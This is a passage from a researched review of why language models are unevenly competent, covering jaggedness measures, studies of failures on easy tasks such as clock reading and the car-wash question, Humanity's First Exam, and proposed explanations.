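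J depends as much on which people the models are compared with. Morris and colleagues use a group they treat as experts for mathematics and ordinary adults for the puzzles. If they had used ordinary adults for mathematics too, and those adults averaged 1 out of 15 on the AIME with a standard deviation of 1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics z-score would be above 8, clipping would reduce it to 3, and J would rise to 2.01. If instead the AIME figures stayed as they were but the puzzle figures came from practised solvers who averaged 85%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the puzzle z-score would be −5.5, clipping would make it −3, and J would be about 2.5. Neither baseline is wrong. Morris and colleagues note that data on average adults may be easier to obtain, while experts are the better comparison for skills that matter to safety or the economy. Two published values of J are comparable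 only if the tasks, the people and the clipping limit are the same.

The human averages would also make even a perfect model count as somewhat jagged. Full marks on both tests would give z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and therefore J = 0.47, because people find the contest harder than the puzzles.

Because of clipping, further progress on a task leaves J unchanged once a model is 3 standard deviations above people, while progress on its weak tasks lowers J. J can therefore fall, making models look smoother, while the distance between their best and worst performance grows. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, believes this distance is growing, with the best performance rising and the worst still well below human level, but gives no measurements. In the two-test example, where no score reached the clipping limit, the distance between the two z-scores shrank from 3.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.82 for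 Gemini 3 Pro, whose weaker result was above the human average, but two tests are too few to settle whether the distance is growing overall.

The index also misses two of the three patterns. If people score equally well on the mathematics and the chemistry of the invented test, only D counts as jagged. E and F both have J = 0, because each does equally well in the two subjects. Yet F fits Morris and colleagues' description of jaggedness, which is expert-level performance on challenging tasks combined with failure on tasks that are simple for most people. A finer list of tasks would help. If easy and hard mathematics were separate entries, F would have a very low z-score on the easy entry and a high one on the hard entry.

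The right level of detail for the list is an open question. Morris and colleagues discuss lists of ten to twenty broad cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and lists of practical skills, one with about 14,000 entries. They acknowledge that too few categories can hide peaks and dips and that too many make the result unwieldy. Even the longest list would put E's twins in the same category, so J can't detect that pattern.

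### Gaps between the things a system knows

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) deals with unevenness on a much smaller scale. It places all possible questions along a line, with similar questions close together. The correct answer is a number that wanders randomly along the line (Brownian motion), so neighbouring questions usually have close answers, while distant questions may have very different ones. The system has the correct answers at scattered points. For a question between two of these points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the two known answers, which gives the best guess available from those answers.

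The expected squared error of that guess depends on where the question falls:

error = (distance to the known point on the left × distance to the known point on the right) / length of the gap

The system's expected error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of the gap between two known points, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Averaged over the whole gap, it is a sixth of the length. The system is therefore less reliable in wide gaps, and a user who can't see the known points can't tell which gaps are wide.

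Users also land in wide gaps more often than a list of the gaps would suggest. Take a stretch of ten units divided into a gap of 1 and a gap of 9. The mean gap is 5. But a question that falls at random somewhere on the stretch lands in the short gap one time in ten and in the long one nine times in ten, so the expected size of the gap around it is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. For example, more bus passengers arrive during a long interval between buses than during a short one, so the typical passenger waits longer than you would expect from the timetable's average interval. In Gans's main case, the known points are scattered completely at random, so the gap around a random question is on average exactly twice the mean gap.

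This difference can reverse a user's decision to rely on the system. Gans assumes that relying on it is worth 1 − error/q to the user, where q is high for somebody who can tolerate or easily catch mistakes, and that not using it is worth 0. With q = 1, a user who went by the mean gap of 5 would expect an error of 5/6, or 0.83, and would rely on the system. The true expected error is 8.2/6, or 1.37, so relying on every answer would do more harm than good. If this user could see the known points, they could still benefit by relying on the system only where the expected error is below 1. That includes the whole short gap, where the error never exceeds 0.25, and the parts of the long gap within about 1.15 units of either end. Together these stretches cover about a third of all questions.

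Adding knowledge doesn't remove the unevenness. Doubling the number of known points in the same pattern would shrink the gaps to 0.5 and 4.5, and the average gap around a random question from 8.2 to 4.1. The error would halve, but nine questions in ten would still fall in the longer gaps. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

The argument is weakest in assuming an evaluator who averages over gaps, because a real benchmark averages over questions. If those questions fell along the line in the same way as users' questions, the benchmark would already report an error of 1.37 and nobody would be misled. The argument therefore depends on benchmark questions lying closer to known points than users' questions do. Karpathy (2025) gives some reason to believe this, claiming in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that teams in the laboratories inevitably build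 training exercises close to the benchmarks. But many people ask popular questions, which training texts probably cover densely, and this would make users' experience better than the benchmark suggests. Gans's argument is theoretical, so it can't show which effect is larger.

### Jumps between similar games

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, measured unevenness on this smaller scale in language models. Their program generates two-player betting games similar to poker but with unfamiliar rules, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a particular game in training. They selected 50 varied games and had twelve models play one another in more than 40,000 matches. For each game, they estimated how many chips each model would win or lose against the others.

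They also scored every game on five properties, using simulated play by simple programs:

- how many different situations a player can face
- how much the best move depends on what happens later in the deal
- how much it depends on who the opponent is
- how much a player gains by planning around their own cards
- how costly it is to choose a move slightly worse than the best one

A model that wins steadily more as one of these properties increases isn't jagged in the relevant sense, since anyone who knew the trend could predict its results. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth surface to each model's strength over the five properties. They predicted the model's strength on each game from its results on the other 49, so that a game couldn't pull the surface towards itself, and compared the prediction with the actual strength. Their measure of local jaggedness is the spread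 of these differences once they have taken out the part due to chance:

local jaggedness = √(variance of the differences − variance due to the limited number of matches)

If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.5 and luck alone would produce 0.4, the local jaggedness would be √(0.25 − 0.16), or 0.3. Without this correction, a model that played only a few deals of each game would look erratic even if its skill were perfectly even, just as candidate C's wrong answers are scattered at any single sitting. Shadarevian and colleagues also calculated the ratio of the variation from models doing unusually well or badly on particular games to the variation from models differing in overall strength. Correcting for chance reduced this ratio from 0.62 to 0.34.

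Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest player in the tournament, was also by far the most jagged, at 0.35 on a scale that adjusts for each game's stakes. Qwen 3.5 was at 0.17, and the leading models in the spring round were between 0.08 and 0.12. The values for three models added in September, including GPT-6 Astra, are less precise because they faced only one opponent on most games.

These numbers depend on the five properties. If two games matched on all five but differed in another way that affects play, the measure would count a model's different results on them as a jump, although a sixth property might have predicted the difference. Strength is also relative to the other players, so when one model does very badly at a game, its opponents look slightly stronger there. The measure also uses no information about what people find difficult, so, like J, it can't detect inversions. A model that did badly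 at simple games and well at complicated ones could have a perfectly smooth surface.

### Jagged by whose standard

Morris and colleagues describe jaggedness as "an inherently anthropocentric concept", because their index compares models with people. By construction, the average person in the reference group has a z-score of 0 on every task, and therefore no jaggedness (J = 0), however strange the human mix of talents might be.

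If language models were the reference group, people would be the jagged ones. They see at once whether two circles overlap, but hardly anyone can name thousands of kinds of dogs and flowers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point about Mollick's picture of the frontier, arguing that a human frontier drawn on it would cross the AI one everywhere. In his 2025 review, Karpathy reproduced a drawing that he liked because it gives both human and artificial intelligence a jagged outline. In *The space of minds*, he calls animal intelligence a single point in a large space of possible intelligences, produced by a very particular kind of optimisation. On that view, there is no reason to expect a language model to have the same strengths and weaknesses as a human.

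In 2024 Karpathy contrasted models with humans, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities he described as highly correlated. Human abilities can be correlated and still uneven. People who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others, but people in general are good at recognising faces and bad at multiplying long numbers in their heads.

The correlation makes individuals less jagged than they would otherwise be. To estimate roughly how much, suppose one group of people took both the mathematics contest and the puzzles, their scores followed normal distributions, and J measured each person against the group. If the two skills were unrelated, about 3% of people would have a J of at least 1.50, the value for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 20% would have a J of at least 0.91, the value for Gemini 3 Pro. With a correlation of 0.5 between the skills, the shares would be about 0.3% and 7%,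 so Gemini 3 Pro's value would be unremarkable in a person. This calculation doesn't apply to the patterns of E and F, which J doesn't detect.

The objection shows that a high J isn't a defect in itself. It does less to answer the practical worry, because the people who use these systems judge difficulty by human standards and will go on doing so. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe jaggedness as a departure from expectations based on human capabilities, and those expectations mislead workers into trusting wrong answers. Coey grants that humans are jagged relative to one another, but worries that AI may be jagged in an "alien way" that existing institutions weren't built to handle. A hospital, for example, gives simple cases to junior doctors and hard ones to specialists, which would be a poor way to divide work with F.

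Some unevenness is a fault by anyone's standard. If a model gives different answers to a question and its paraphrase, at least one is wrong. E's twin questions are slightly more debatable, because someone has to decide that changing the numbers leaves a question essentially the same, and two sums that look alike to a person may be quite different for a system that processes text in tokens. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated the similarity of their games from simulated play instead of relying on human impressions, and they still found jumps.

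Difficulty inversions depend on the human ordering of questions. If F's questions were ranked by how many language models solve them, and other models shared F's weaknesses, F would have no inversions. But that ranking wouldn't help a person deciding which questions to give F, because they would normally know only which ones people find easy.

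## Failures on tasks that people find easy

Language models fail some tasks that most people find easy, and several studies have counted these failures. It is harder to establish how often they happen in ordinary use, because researchers have usually picked the tasks after seeing a model get them wrong. Such a collection can prove that these failures exist, but a model's failure rate on it depends largely on how the researchers chose the tasks.

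### Consultants working with GPT-4

In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues worked with Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm, to run the randomised experiment that introduced the "jagged frontier". The 758 consultants who took part each did a task without AI to give a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus some training in writing prompts.

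One group of 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. The work had 18 parts, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release, and three people graded each answer from 1 to 10. The other 373 consultants advised the head of an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion, so a careless reader would miss the right answer.

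| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: average grade | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last part | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: rated coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

GPT-4 made the consultants faster on both tasks. It improved their work on the shoe project, but on the brand case their rate of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower, with the two AI groups combined. The journal's abstract describes consultants with AI as 19% less likely to reach the right answer, but a fall of 19 points from 84.5% means they were about 23% less likely. So of every 100 consultants who would have solved the case alone, at least 23 or so missed it with GPT-4.

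Graders also rated the AI groups' advice on the brand case as more coherent, although more of it was wrong. A manager who judged the advice by how well it read would have been less likely to notice a mistake. The group with training did worst, but this may be chance. With about 120 people in each group, two equally good groups would differ by 10.6 points or more about one time in twelve.

All of these figures describe people using a model, not GPT-4's own accuracy, and they understate its failure on the brand case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion from the instructions and files alone. About 65% of the consultants with access to GPT-4 still got the answer right, because they noticed the problem or relied on their own analysis.

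The larger limitation is the choice of tasks. The researchers tested both sets on GPT-4 in advance and adjusted them until it could do one set but not the other. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 can fail a case that 84.5% of consultants solve unaided, and that experienced professionals don't reliably notice when they are working on such a case. It doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks, because it used only one. The researchers meant the two sets to be of comparable complexity, but the shoe project has no right answer, so the two can't be compared on a common scale. The version of GPT-4 they used dates from April 2023.

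### Errors at every level of difficulty

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested three families of models: OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open model built by an international group of researchers. Each family included smaller and larger models, some further trained to follow instructions. The tasks, which weren't chosen from known failures, were addition, anagrams, a geography task about nearby cities, science questions, and rearranging information into a requested form.

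For most tasks, Zhou's team graded each item's difficulty by a feature that makes it harder for people, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram, and calibrated the scale with people's ratings. They sorted the models' replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant means that the model declined or didn't address the question.

Items that people find easier were also easier for the models on average, so few real models resemble the invented system F, which failed every easy question and solved every hard one. But the larger, instruction-trained models still made errors even on the easiest items, and they improved mostly on harder ones.

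Those two results are consistent, and the second can make a model seem more erratic as it improves. Suppose a model gets 97% of easy items and 40% of hard ones right, and its successes are independent. In a randomly chosen pair of one easy and one hard item, it will fail the easy one and solve the hard one 1.2% of the time (0.03 × 0.40). If a better model gets 90% of the hard items right and still 97% of the easy ones, the share of these inverted pairs rises to 2.7% (0.03 × 0.90). Its users will see more than twice as many inversions, even though it is at least as accurate on both kinds of item.

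The title of the *Nature* paper "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" is easier to dispute than its findings. The larger models gave more correct answers than the smaller ones. Zhou's team called them less reliable because they also gave wrong answers where earlier models had avoided the question, and because people checking the replies often accepted wrong ones. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a model to decline questions it can't answer. But some of the avoidance in early models was off-topic text, and replacing it with an attempt at an answer isn't obviously a loss. The results are also dated, since the newest model in the study was GPT-4 and none was a reasoning model.

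### Clocks and the car wash

Reading analog clocks became a well-known example of model failure in 2026 because the task is so simple. The 2026 *AI Index*, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reported that the best model read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. Reading a clock means telling the hands apart and judging two angles. The hour hand moves 30 degrees in an hour and the minute hand 6 degrees in a minute, so a small misjudgement can make the answer wrong. People also missed about one reading in ten, so the test wasn't trivial, but a gap of 40 points is too large to blame on awkward clock faces.

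The other case is a single question, in which somebody who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Opper, a company that sells software for building on language models, asked 53 models this question, and in one run 42 of them recommended walking.

One attempt per model is weak evidence of how reliable any of them is, so Opper repeated the question ten times with each. Only five models answered correctly every time, so several of the 11 that passed the first run had been lucky. Opper also had about 10,000 people answer the question, and 71.5% correctly chose driving. Since more than a quarter of people got it wrong too, the models' failures are a little less damning than they looked when the question spread on social media.

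Thousands of people have discussed the car-wash question and its answer online, and those discussions are likely to end up in the text from which later models learn. A newer model that passes may therefore have learned only this answer. The sample of 53 also mixed leading models with small and older ones, so the 42 failures don't reflect how the best chatbots performed.

Clock reading is a better test in this respect because a researcher can draw new clocks. It is also one of a wider class of tasks that involve judging positions and directions in a picture, and a much larger exam tested models on these tasks in November 2026.

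### How Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues published on 24 November 2026, has 544 questions that people are supposed to find easy. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The question about mugs without steam is one of the 544, and the right answer is 4. In another, the model sees a neon sign and must list the colour of the third letter of each word, in order.

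The team began with posts on X and Reddit in which users had shared elementary mistakes by newly released models. They used these posts, public lists of failures and school-level reasoning tests to assemble 500 trial questions, which they sorted into 23 narrow skills such as counting objects, identifying colours and following formatting instructions. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, that could not have been in any model's training data. Each seed had to test a single skill and meet two other conditions.

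In May and June 2026 the team first gave every candidate seed four times to each of five models. The models were the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The team kept a seed only if at least one model got it wrong at least once.

The second condition required reviewers to agree that the task was easy to explain, that somebody without special knowledge could solve it, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd, a property the team calls "shock value". In all, 321 seeds met the conditions. The finished exam covers 20 of the skills with 136 families of questions, each made up of a seed and three variations on it. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variations change the wording, the objects or the layout but not the logic.

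### Sixteen right answers in a row

The main score on the exam is family pass^4, which extends pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all of k attempts, from one question to four. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which makes sixteen right answers. If p₁ to p₄ are its success probabilities on the four questions and the attempts are independent, then for one family:

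family pass^4 = p₁⁴ × p₂⁴ × p₃⁴ × p₄⁴

The score for the exam is the average over the 136 families. According to Faisal, the team put each question to each model six times, without web search or the ability to run code. Six attempts contain 15 different groups of four, so the standard estimator described earlier gives a question 15/15 if all six answers are right, 5/15 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and nothing otherwise. If the estimate for a family is the product of its four questions' estimates, a few slips cost a great deal:

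| Right answers out of six on each question | Single-attempt accuracy | Estimated family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 100% | 100% |
| 5, 6, 6, 6 | 95.8% | 33.3% |
| 5, 5, 6, 6 | 91.7% | 11.1% |
| 3, 6, 6, 6 | 87.5% | 0% |

The exam is very strict towards candidate C, who answers every item correctly nine times in ten. C's family pass^4 would be 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%, compared with 65.6% on ordinary pass^4. The weakest of the 18 models that Kelly's team tested had a similar score, 18.6%.

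A low score on a family can have different causes. The last row of the table could describe a model that has trouble with one particular variation, much as the invented system E solved one question and failed its twin. The third row looks more like bad luck two separate times. Both patterns lower family pass^4, which suits a user who cares only whether the answers will be right, but an engineer can't tell from the score which problem to fix.

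### What the models scored

On a single attempt, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, but their average on family pass^4 was 85.8%. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the lowest family pass^4 score of the five, at 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was not among the five, got 73.7%.

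The two scores together show that Astra made no mistakes on most families and several on a small number. If Astra had been a pure case of C, with the same 97.8% chance of answering every question correctly, its family pass^4 would have been 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, but the actual figure was 92.4%. Six attempts at 544 questions make 3,264 answers, of which roughly 72 were wrong. Those errors lowered the family score by the equivalent of about 10 families out of 136, or one family for about every seven wrong answers.

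The models seldom failed a family outright. Kelly and colleagues also report family pass@4, the share of families that a model can solve at least once, and it was 100% for each of the top five. It was at least 98.5% for all 12 models in a selection from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but their family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The team call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1.

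This result bears on candidate B, who fails the same easy items at every sitting. B's pattern has nearly disappeared from questions of this kind among the best models of November 2026. These models can do the tasks, though they still sometimes fail on a small set of question families. A user who asks again will often get the right answer, but one success is weak evidence that the model will succeed next time.

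Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the team calculated error bars by resampling whole families of questions 10,000 times. Each time, a computer drew 136 families at random from the exam, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score to see how much it varied. Resampling families is the right choice because four versions of one question are not independent evidence. For a model near 86%, the standard error can't be much more than 3 points. Astra's 12-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore unlikely to be due to the particular families in the exam, but a gap of two or three points between neighbouring models could easily be.

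### Pictures cause most of the errors

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. These included misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting distinct objects (23%), according to Rojas.

Picture questions supplied at least 73% of the errors partly because they make up 58% of the exam. It has 316 questions with a picture, in 79 families, and 228 with text alone, in 57 families. A model was about twice as likely, or more, to get a picture question wrong as a text question, which is a smaller difference than the 73% figure alone suggests.

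Kelly and colleagues also found that letting a model reason for longer before it answers helped much less on pictures than on text and symbols. A slower, more expensive setting is therefore less likely to fix a wrong count from a photograph than a mistake in arithmetic.

Conclusions about single skills are much less certain than those about pictures and text, because one bad family halves the score on a skill that has only two. Following unusual constraints has 13 families, executing rules step by step has 8, common-sense physics has 4, basic arithmetic has 3, and reasoning about causes has 2.

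### How people did on the same questions

According to Faisal, the team had four people independently answer the seeds to check whether the exam was easy for people, as intended. Every seed in the finished exam was answered correctly by at least three of them. Their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%.

The best models scored 96% to 98% on one attempt, higher than the average human rater. The comparison is loose, because the models' score covers the whole exam and the raters answered seed questions. Still, the results don't support the simple claim that people get these questions right and models get them wrong. People also make careless mistakes on easy questions, particularly when counting things in a cluttered picture.

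The human score may overstate the raters' accuracy. The exam excluded any seed that two of the four raters answered incorrectly. This removed some questions that are harder than they look, but also some that the raters missed by chance. New raters would probably score slightly lower on the same questions.

Nobody has reported a family pass^4 for people. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly and each attempt were independent, their score would be 0.908¹⁶, or about 21%, near the bottom of the table with the weakest model. But that calculation almost certainly underrates people, because someone who has worked out how to read a neon sign would remember the answer on the second attempt and would find the three variations easier too. A language model that starts each attempt afresh can't benefit from earlier attempts in this way. To compare them fairly, researchers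 would have to ask the same person the same questions weeks apart, as Ulery's team did with the fingerprint examiners.

Another reason to separate the average person from people as a group is that, by the rule for selecting seeds, a majority vote among the four raters would have been right on every seed. A second or third person would therefore have caught most human mistakes on this exam. Whether other models would catch a model's errors depends on how much they share its weak spots. If they all miscount objects in the same kinds of picture, a vote among them won't help much.

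### Why the failure rates don't describe ordinary easy tasks

The best models got 2% to 4% of single attempts wrong on Humanity's First Exam. The exam excludes questions that all five models on its panel always answered correctly, so this error rate doesn't apply to easy questions in general.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a set of 10,000 easy questions contains 9,900 that every model has a 99.9% chance of answering correctly and 100 that every model has an 80% chance of answering correctly. A model that answered all 10,000 would be wrong about 0.3% of the time. The team's filter puts each question to five models four times each and keeps it if any of the 20 answers is wrong. It would keep about 196 questions from the first group and 99 from the second. The same models would get about 6.8% of these 295 questions wrong, more than twenty times their error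 rate on the full set.

The real effect is probably smaller than this for the newest models. The team filtered the seeds in May and June against models that were already several months old when the exam appeared, and newer models may correctly answer questions that Claude Opus 4.7 got wrong. The filter also let in some questions because one model failed one attempt by chance, and those would look easy again on a second test. Both factors raise the later scores towards what models would get on ordinary easy questions, but there is no way to tell how close they have come.

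The panel may also have biased the exam against Google's and Anthropic's models. It included two models from each of those companies but only one from OpenAI, so a weakness peculiar to Gemini or Claude had twice as many chances to get a question into the exam as one peculiar to GPT. OpenAI's lead may be unrelated, but the imbalance is a reason not to assume that the ranking holds for easy questions in general.

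The requirement of shock value similarly limits the exam's use as evidence of jaggedness. Reviewers kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd, so every failure in the exam is surprising by design. The exam therefore can't be used to find out what share of models' failures are surprising.

The scores are still useful for comparing models on a fixed list of known weaknesses and for tracking whether those weaknesses go away. Because the team wrote the seeds themselves and keep 432 of the 544 questions private, developers can't train their models on the whole exam. But outsiders can inspect only the 112 public questions, and have to trust Google that the rest are as easy and as clearly worded.

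Future versions will have the same bias. Google opened a competition alongside the exam, with prizes worth $50,000 for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and Rojas expects the winning entries to shape later editions. This is a sensible way to keep a test difficult, but estimating how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks would take a different procedure. Researchers would draw questions at random from what people ask, have other people confirm which are easy, and only then look at how the models answered.

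## Explanations of uneven competence

Researchers have offered at least five explanations for why models fail at tasks people find easy. These explanations are compatible, since one mistake can have several causes, but they rest on different kinds of evidence. Tests on full-sized language models support two of them, the effects of unusual answers and misleading cues. The most detailed account of how training leaves gaps in a network's knowledge is based on networks far smaller than any chatbot. The explanations also lead to different predictions about which failures will disappear.

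### Training on what a program can check

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's view that reinforcement learning with a program as the scorer became a major new stage of training in 2025.

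A model can practise a task in this way only if the task can be restarted, attempted many times and marked automatically, as Karpathy points out in *Verifiability*. Code that a program can test and mathematics problems with known answers qualify, but strategic advice doesn't. Skill at tasks that no program can mark has to come from imitation or generalisation, so Karpathy expects models to overtake top experts on checkable tasks and lag on many others. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei likewise expects AI to be much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify.

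The evidence for this explanation is mostly the uneven competence itself. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* describes a contrast Karpathy drew in April 2026 between ChatGPT's free voice mode, which fumbled very simple questions, and OpenAI's best paid coding model, which could spend an hour restructuring a large body of code. But he was comparing an old free product with a new expensive one, so the kind of task can't explain the whole gap.

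Many of the easy tasks that models fail, such as reading clocks, are also easy to check. Karpathy has since added that commercial value also matters, because developers choose training material for work that brings in revenue. He says he still isn't fully satisfied with this explanation. It does fit the clock example, since reading clocks has little commercial value.

If Karpathy is right, failures on tasks that a program can check should disappear soon after a developer decides to train on them, and public embarrassment may be enough to prompt that decision. Failures on other tasks should last longer. In 2025 there were rumours that OpenAI had a universal verifier, which would have extended this kind of training to every field, but The Decoder noted that nothing concrete had followed.

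### Unusual tasks and unlikely answers

Another explanation is that models are first trained to predict the next word. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that such a system would do better when a task is common in ordinary text and when the question and correct answer are themselves likely text, even on mechanical tasks, where likelihood shouldn't matter. Their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks supported this prediction.

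A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A plausible reason is that when the model's prediction of a letter is uncertain, patterns learned from ordinary text make it favour the familiar word, which helps with ordinary messages and hurts with strange ones.

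Training a model to reason reduces this effect without removing it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Earlier models had shown large gaps between the common and rare versions of five tasks, such as forming an acronym from the first or the second letter of each word, but the o1 preview did about equally well on both versions.

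Scores near 100% can hide a remaining difference, so the team made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more reasoning tokens on rare acronyms than on common ones, although it got 99.9% of the rare ones and 100% of the common ones right.

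Other cipher tests gave similar results. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on the Atbash cipher, which reverses the alphabet and is rarer in training text than the shift cipher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, did better still, so reasoning isn't the only way to do well on it. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) presents a method for generating explicit instructions for a model to follow. The instructions helped most on uncommon shifts, but they didn't help GPT-4o, which often put the letters s and t in the wrong places in the alphabet.

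If this explanation is right, the failures should fade from simple versions of a task as models improve but reappear on harder ones. The cipher tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how large the effect is in the best models of late 2026. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that don't depend on probabilities, such as one that runs code. Chatbots that can run code already have such a component for tasks like ciphers.

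Rarity would also help users spot risks that human difficulty doesn't reveal. A familiar task with an odd twist is riskier than it looks, even if the twist makes the task no harder for a person.

### Cues that outweigh unstated requirements

People seldom write down that a car has to be at the car wash before anyone can wash it, whereas advice to walk short distances is common. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the distance pulls on a model's answer. They used open models, whose internal probabilities anyone can read, and calculated a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

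score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking, which is wrong. The average score of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, was 2.2, so it rated walking about nine times as likely as driving. The researchers then replaced either the goal or the distance in the question and recorded how far the score moved. They did this in three ways, and the last column gives the range across six models:

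| Replacement | The goal becomes | The distance becomes | Effect of distance ÷ effect of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | a blank | a blank | 1.3 to 37 |
| Vaguer phrase | "take care of something" | "not far from my home" | 1.2 to 19 |
| Opposite meaning | "buy a coffee" | "100km away from my home" | 8.7 to 38 |

Li's team originally reported that distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal, but that range comes only from the last row. Moving the car wash 100 km away is a far more drastic change than calling it "not far", so the two columns of replacements aren't equally strong. The team now treats the ratio as a rough ranking. A seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving for all six phrasings of the question, and with the vaguer phrases the goal affected its score about twice as much as the distance did.

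In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on how strong the replacements are, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 km, both for the car wash and for a trip to buy coffee. A model that reasoned from the goal would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. But the models' preferences changed with distance in nearly the same way for both trips, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97 across the seven models. One small model, Qwen3-4B, preferred walking to the car wash at every tested distance up to 800 metres, and walking to the coffee shop up to 5 km, so the need for the car only made it switch to driving at a shorter distance.

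Larger models have a related problem. The team wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a few words, where the change removes the hidden requirement and reverses the best answer. They put them to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and calculated each model's selectivity:

selectivity = share choosing the demanding option when the requirement applies − share choosing it when the requirement doesn't apply

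The test pairs each question with one in which the requirement is absent, so a model that always recommended driving would get every car-wash question right and still score 0. When an object had to be present, as in the car wash, the models chose the demanding option 73% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time. For the other kinds of requirement, the average was at least 92%. When the requirement was absent, the models still chose the demanding option 19% to 28% of the time. Tests that score questions one at a time, such as *BrainBench* (2026), would miss this error of applying a requirement that isn't there. *BrainBench* found 40% average accuracy on brainteasers with an unstated physical requirement, and it also attributes the errors to surface cues.

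Telling models to think harder did little to improve their selectivity. Only one of the twelve planned combinations of prompt and model produced a clear improvement, and it was small. On an earlier benchmark by the same team, telling Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised its overall score from 51.2% to 57.8%, but only because it did better on questions without a hidden requirement. On questions with one, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

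Three members of the team, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), then tested whether two open models lacked the information about the requirement or had it and didn't use it. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether the requirement applied. The probe was right 94.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88% in GPT-OSS-20B. It may partly have picked up differences in wording between the two versions of each question, so these results don't prove that the models understood the requirement.

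The three researchers also ran a question with the requirement stated and again without it, then copied internal activity from the first run into the second. In Qwen3-14B this raised the odds of the right answer about 600-fold. In GPT-OSS-20B it changed almost nothing, although the probe had worked on that model too. So the same kind of mistake may need different fixes in different models.

They report that longer reasoning didn't help either, since raising the limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens hardly changed the results of four models. They also report that switching reasoning on makes models far more likely to apply requirements that are absent. This finding is more doubtful, because step-by-step prompting changed selectivity by less than 1.5 percentage points in the paired test in *The Model Says Walk*. Grading may explain some of the conflict. An automatic grader in that study, whose instructions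 included the hidden requirement, marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the requirement was absent.

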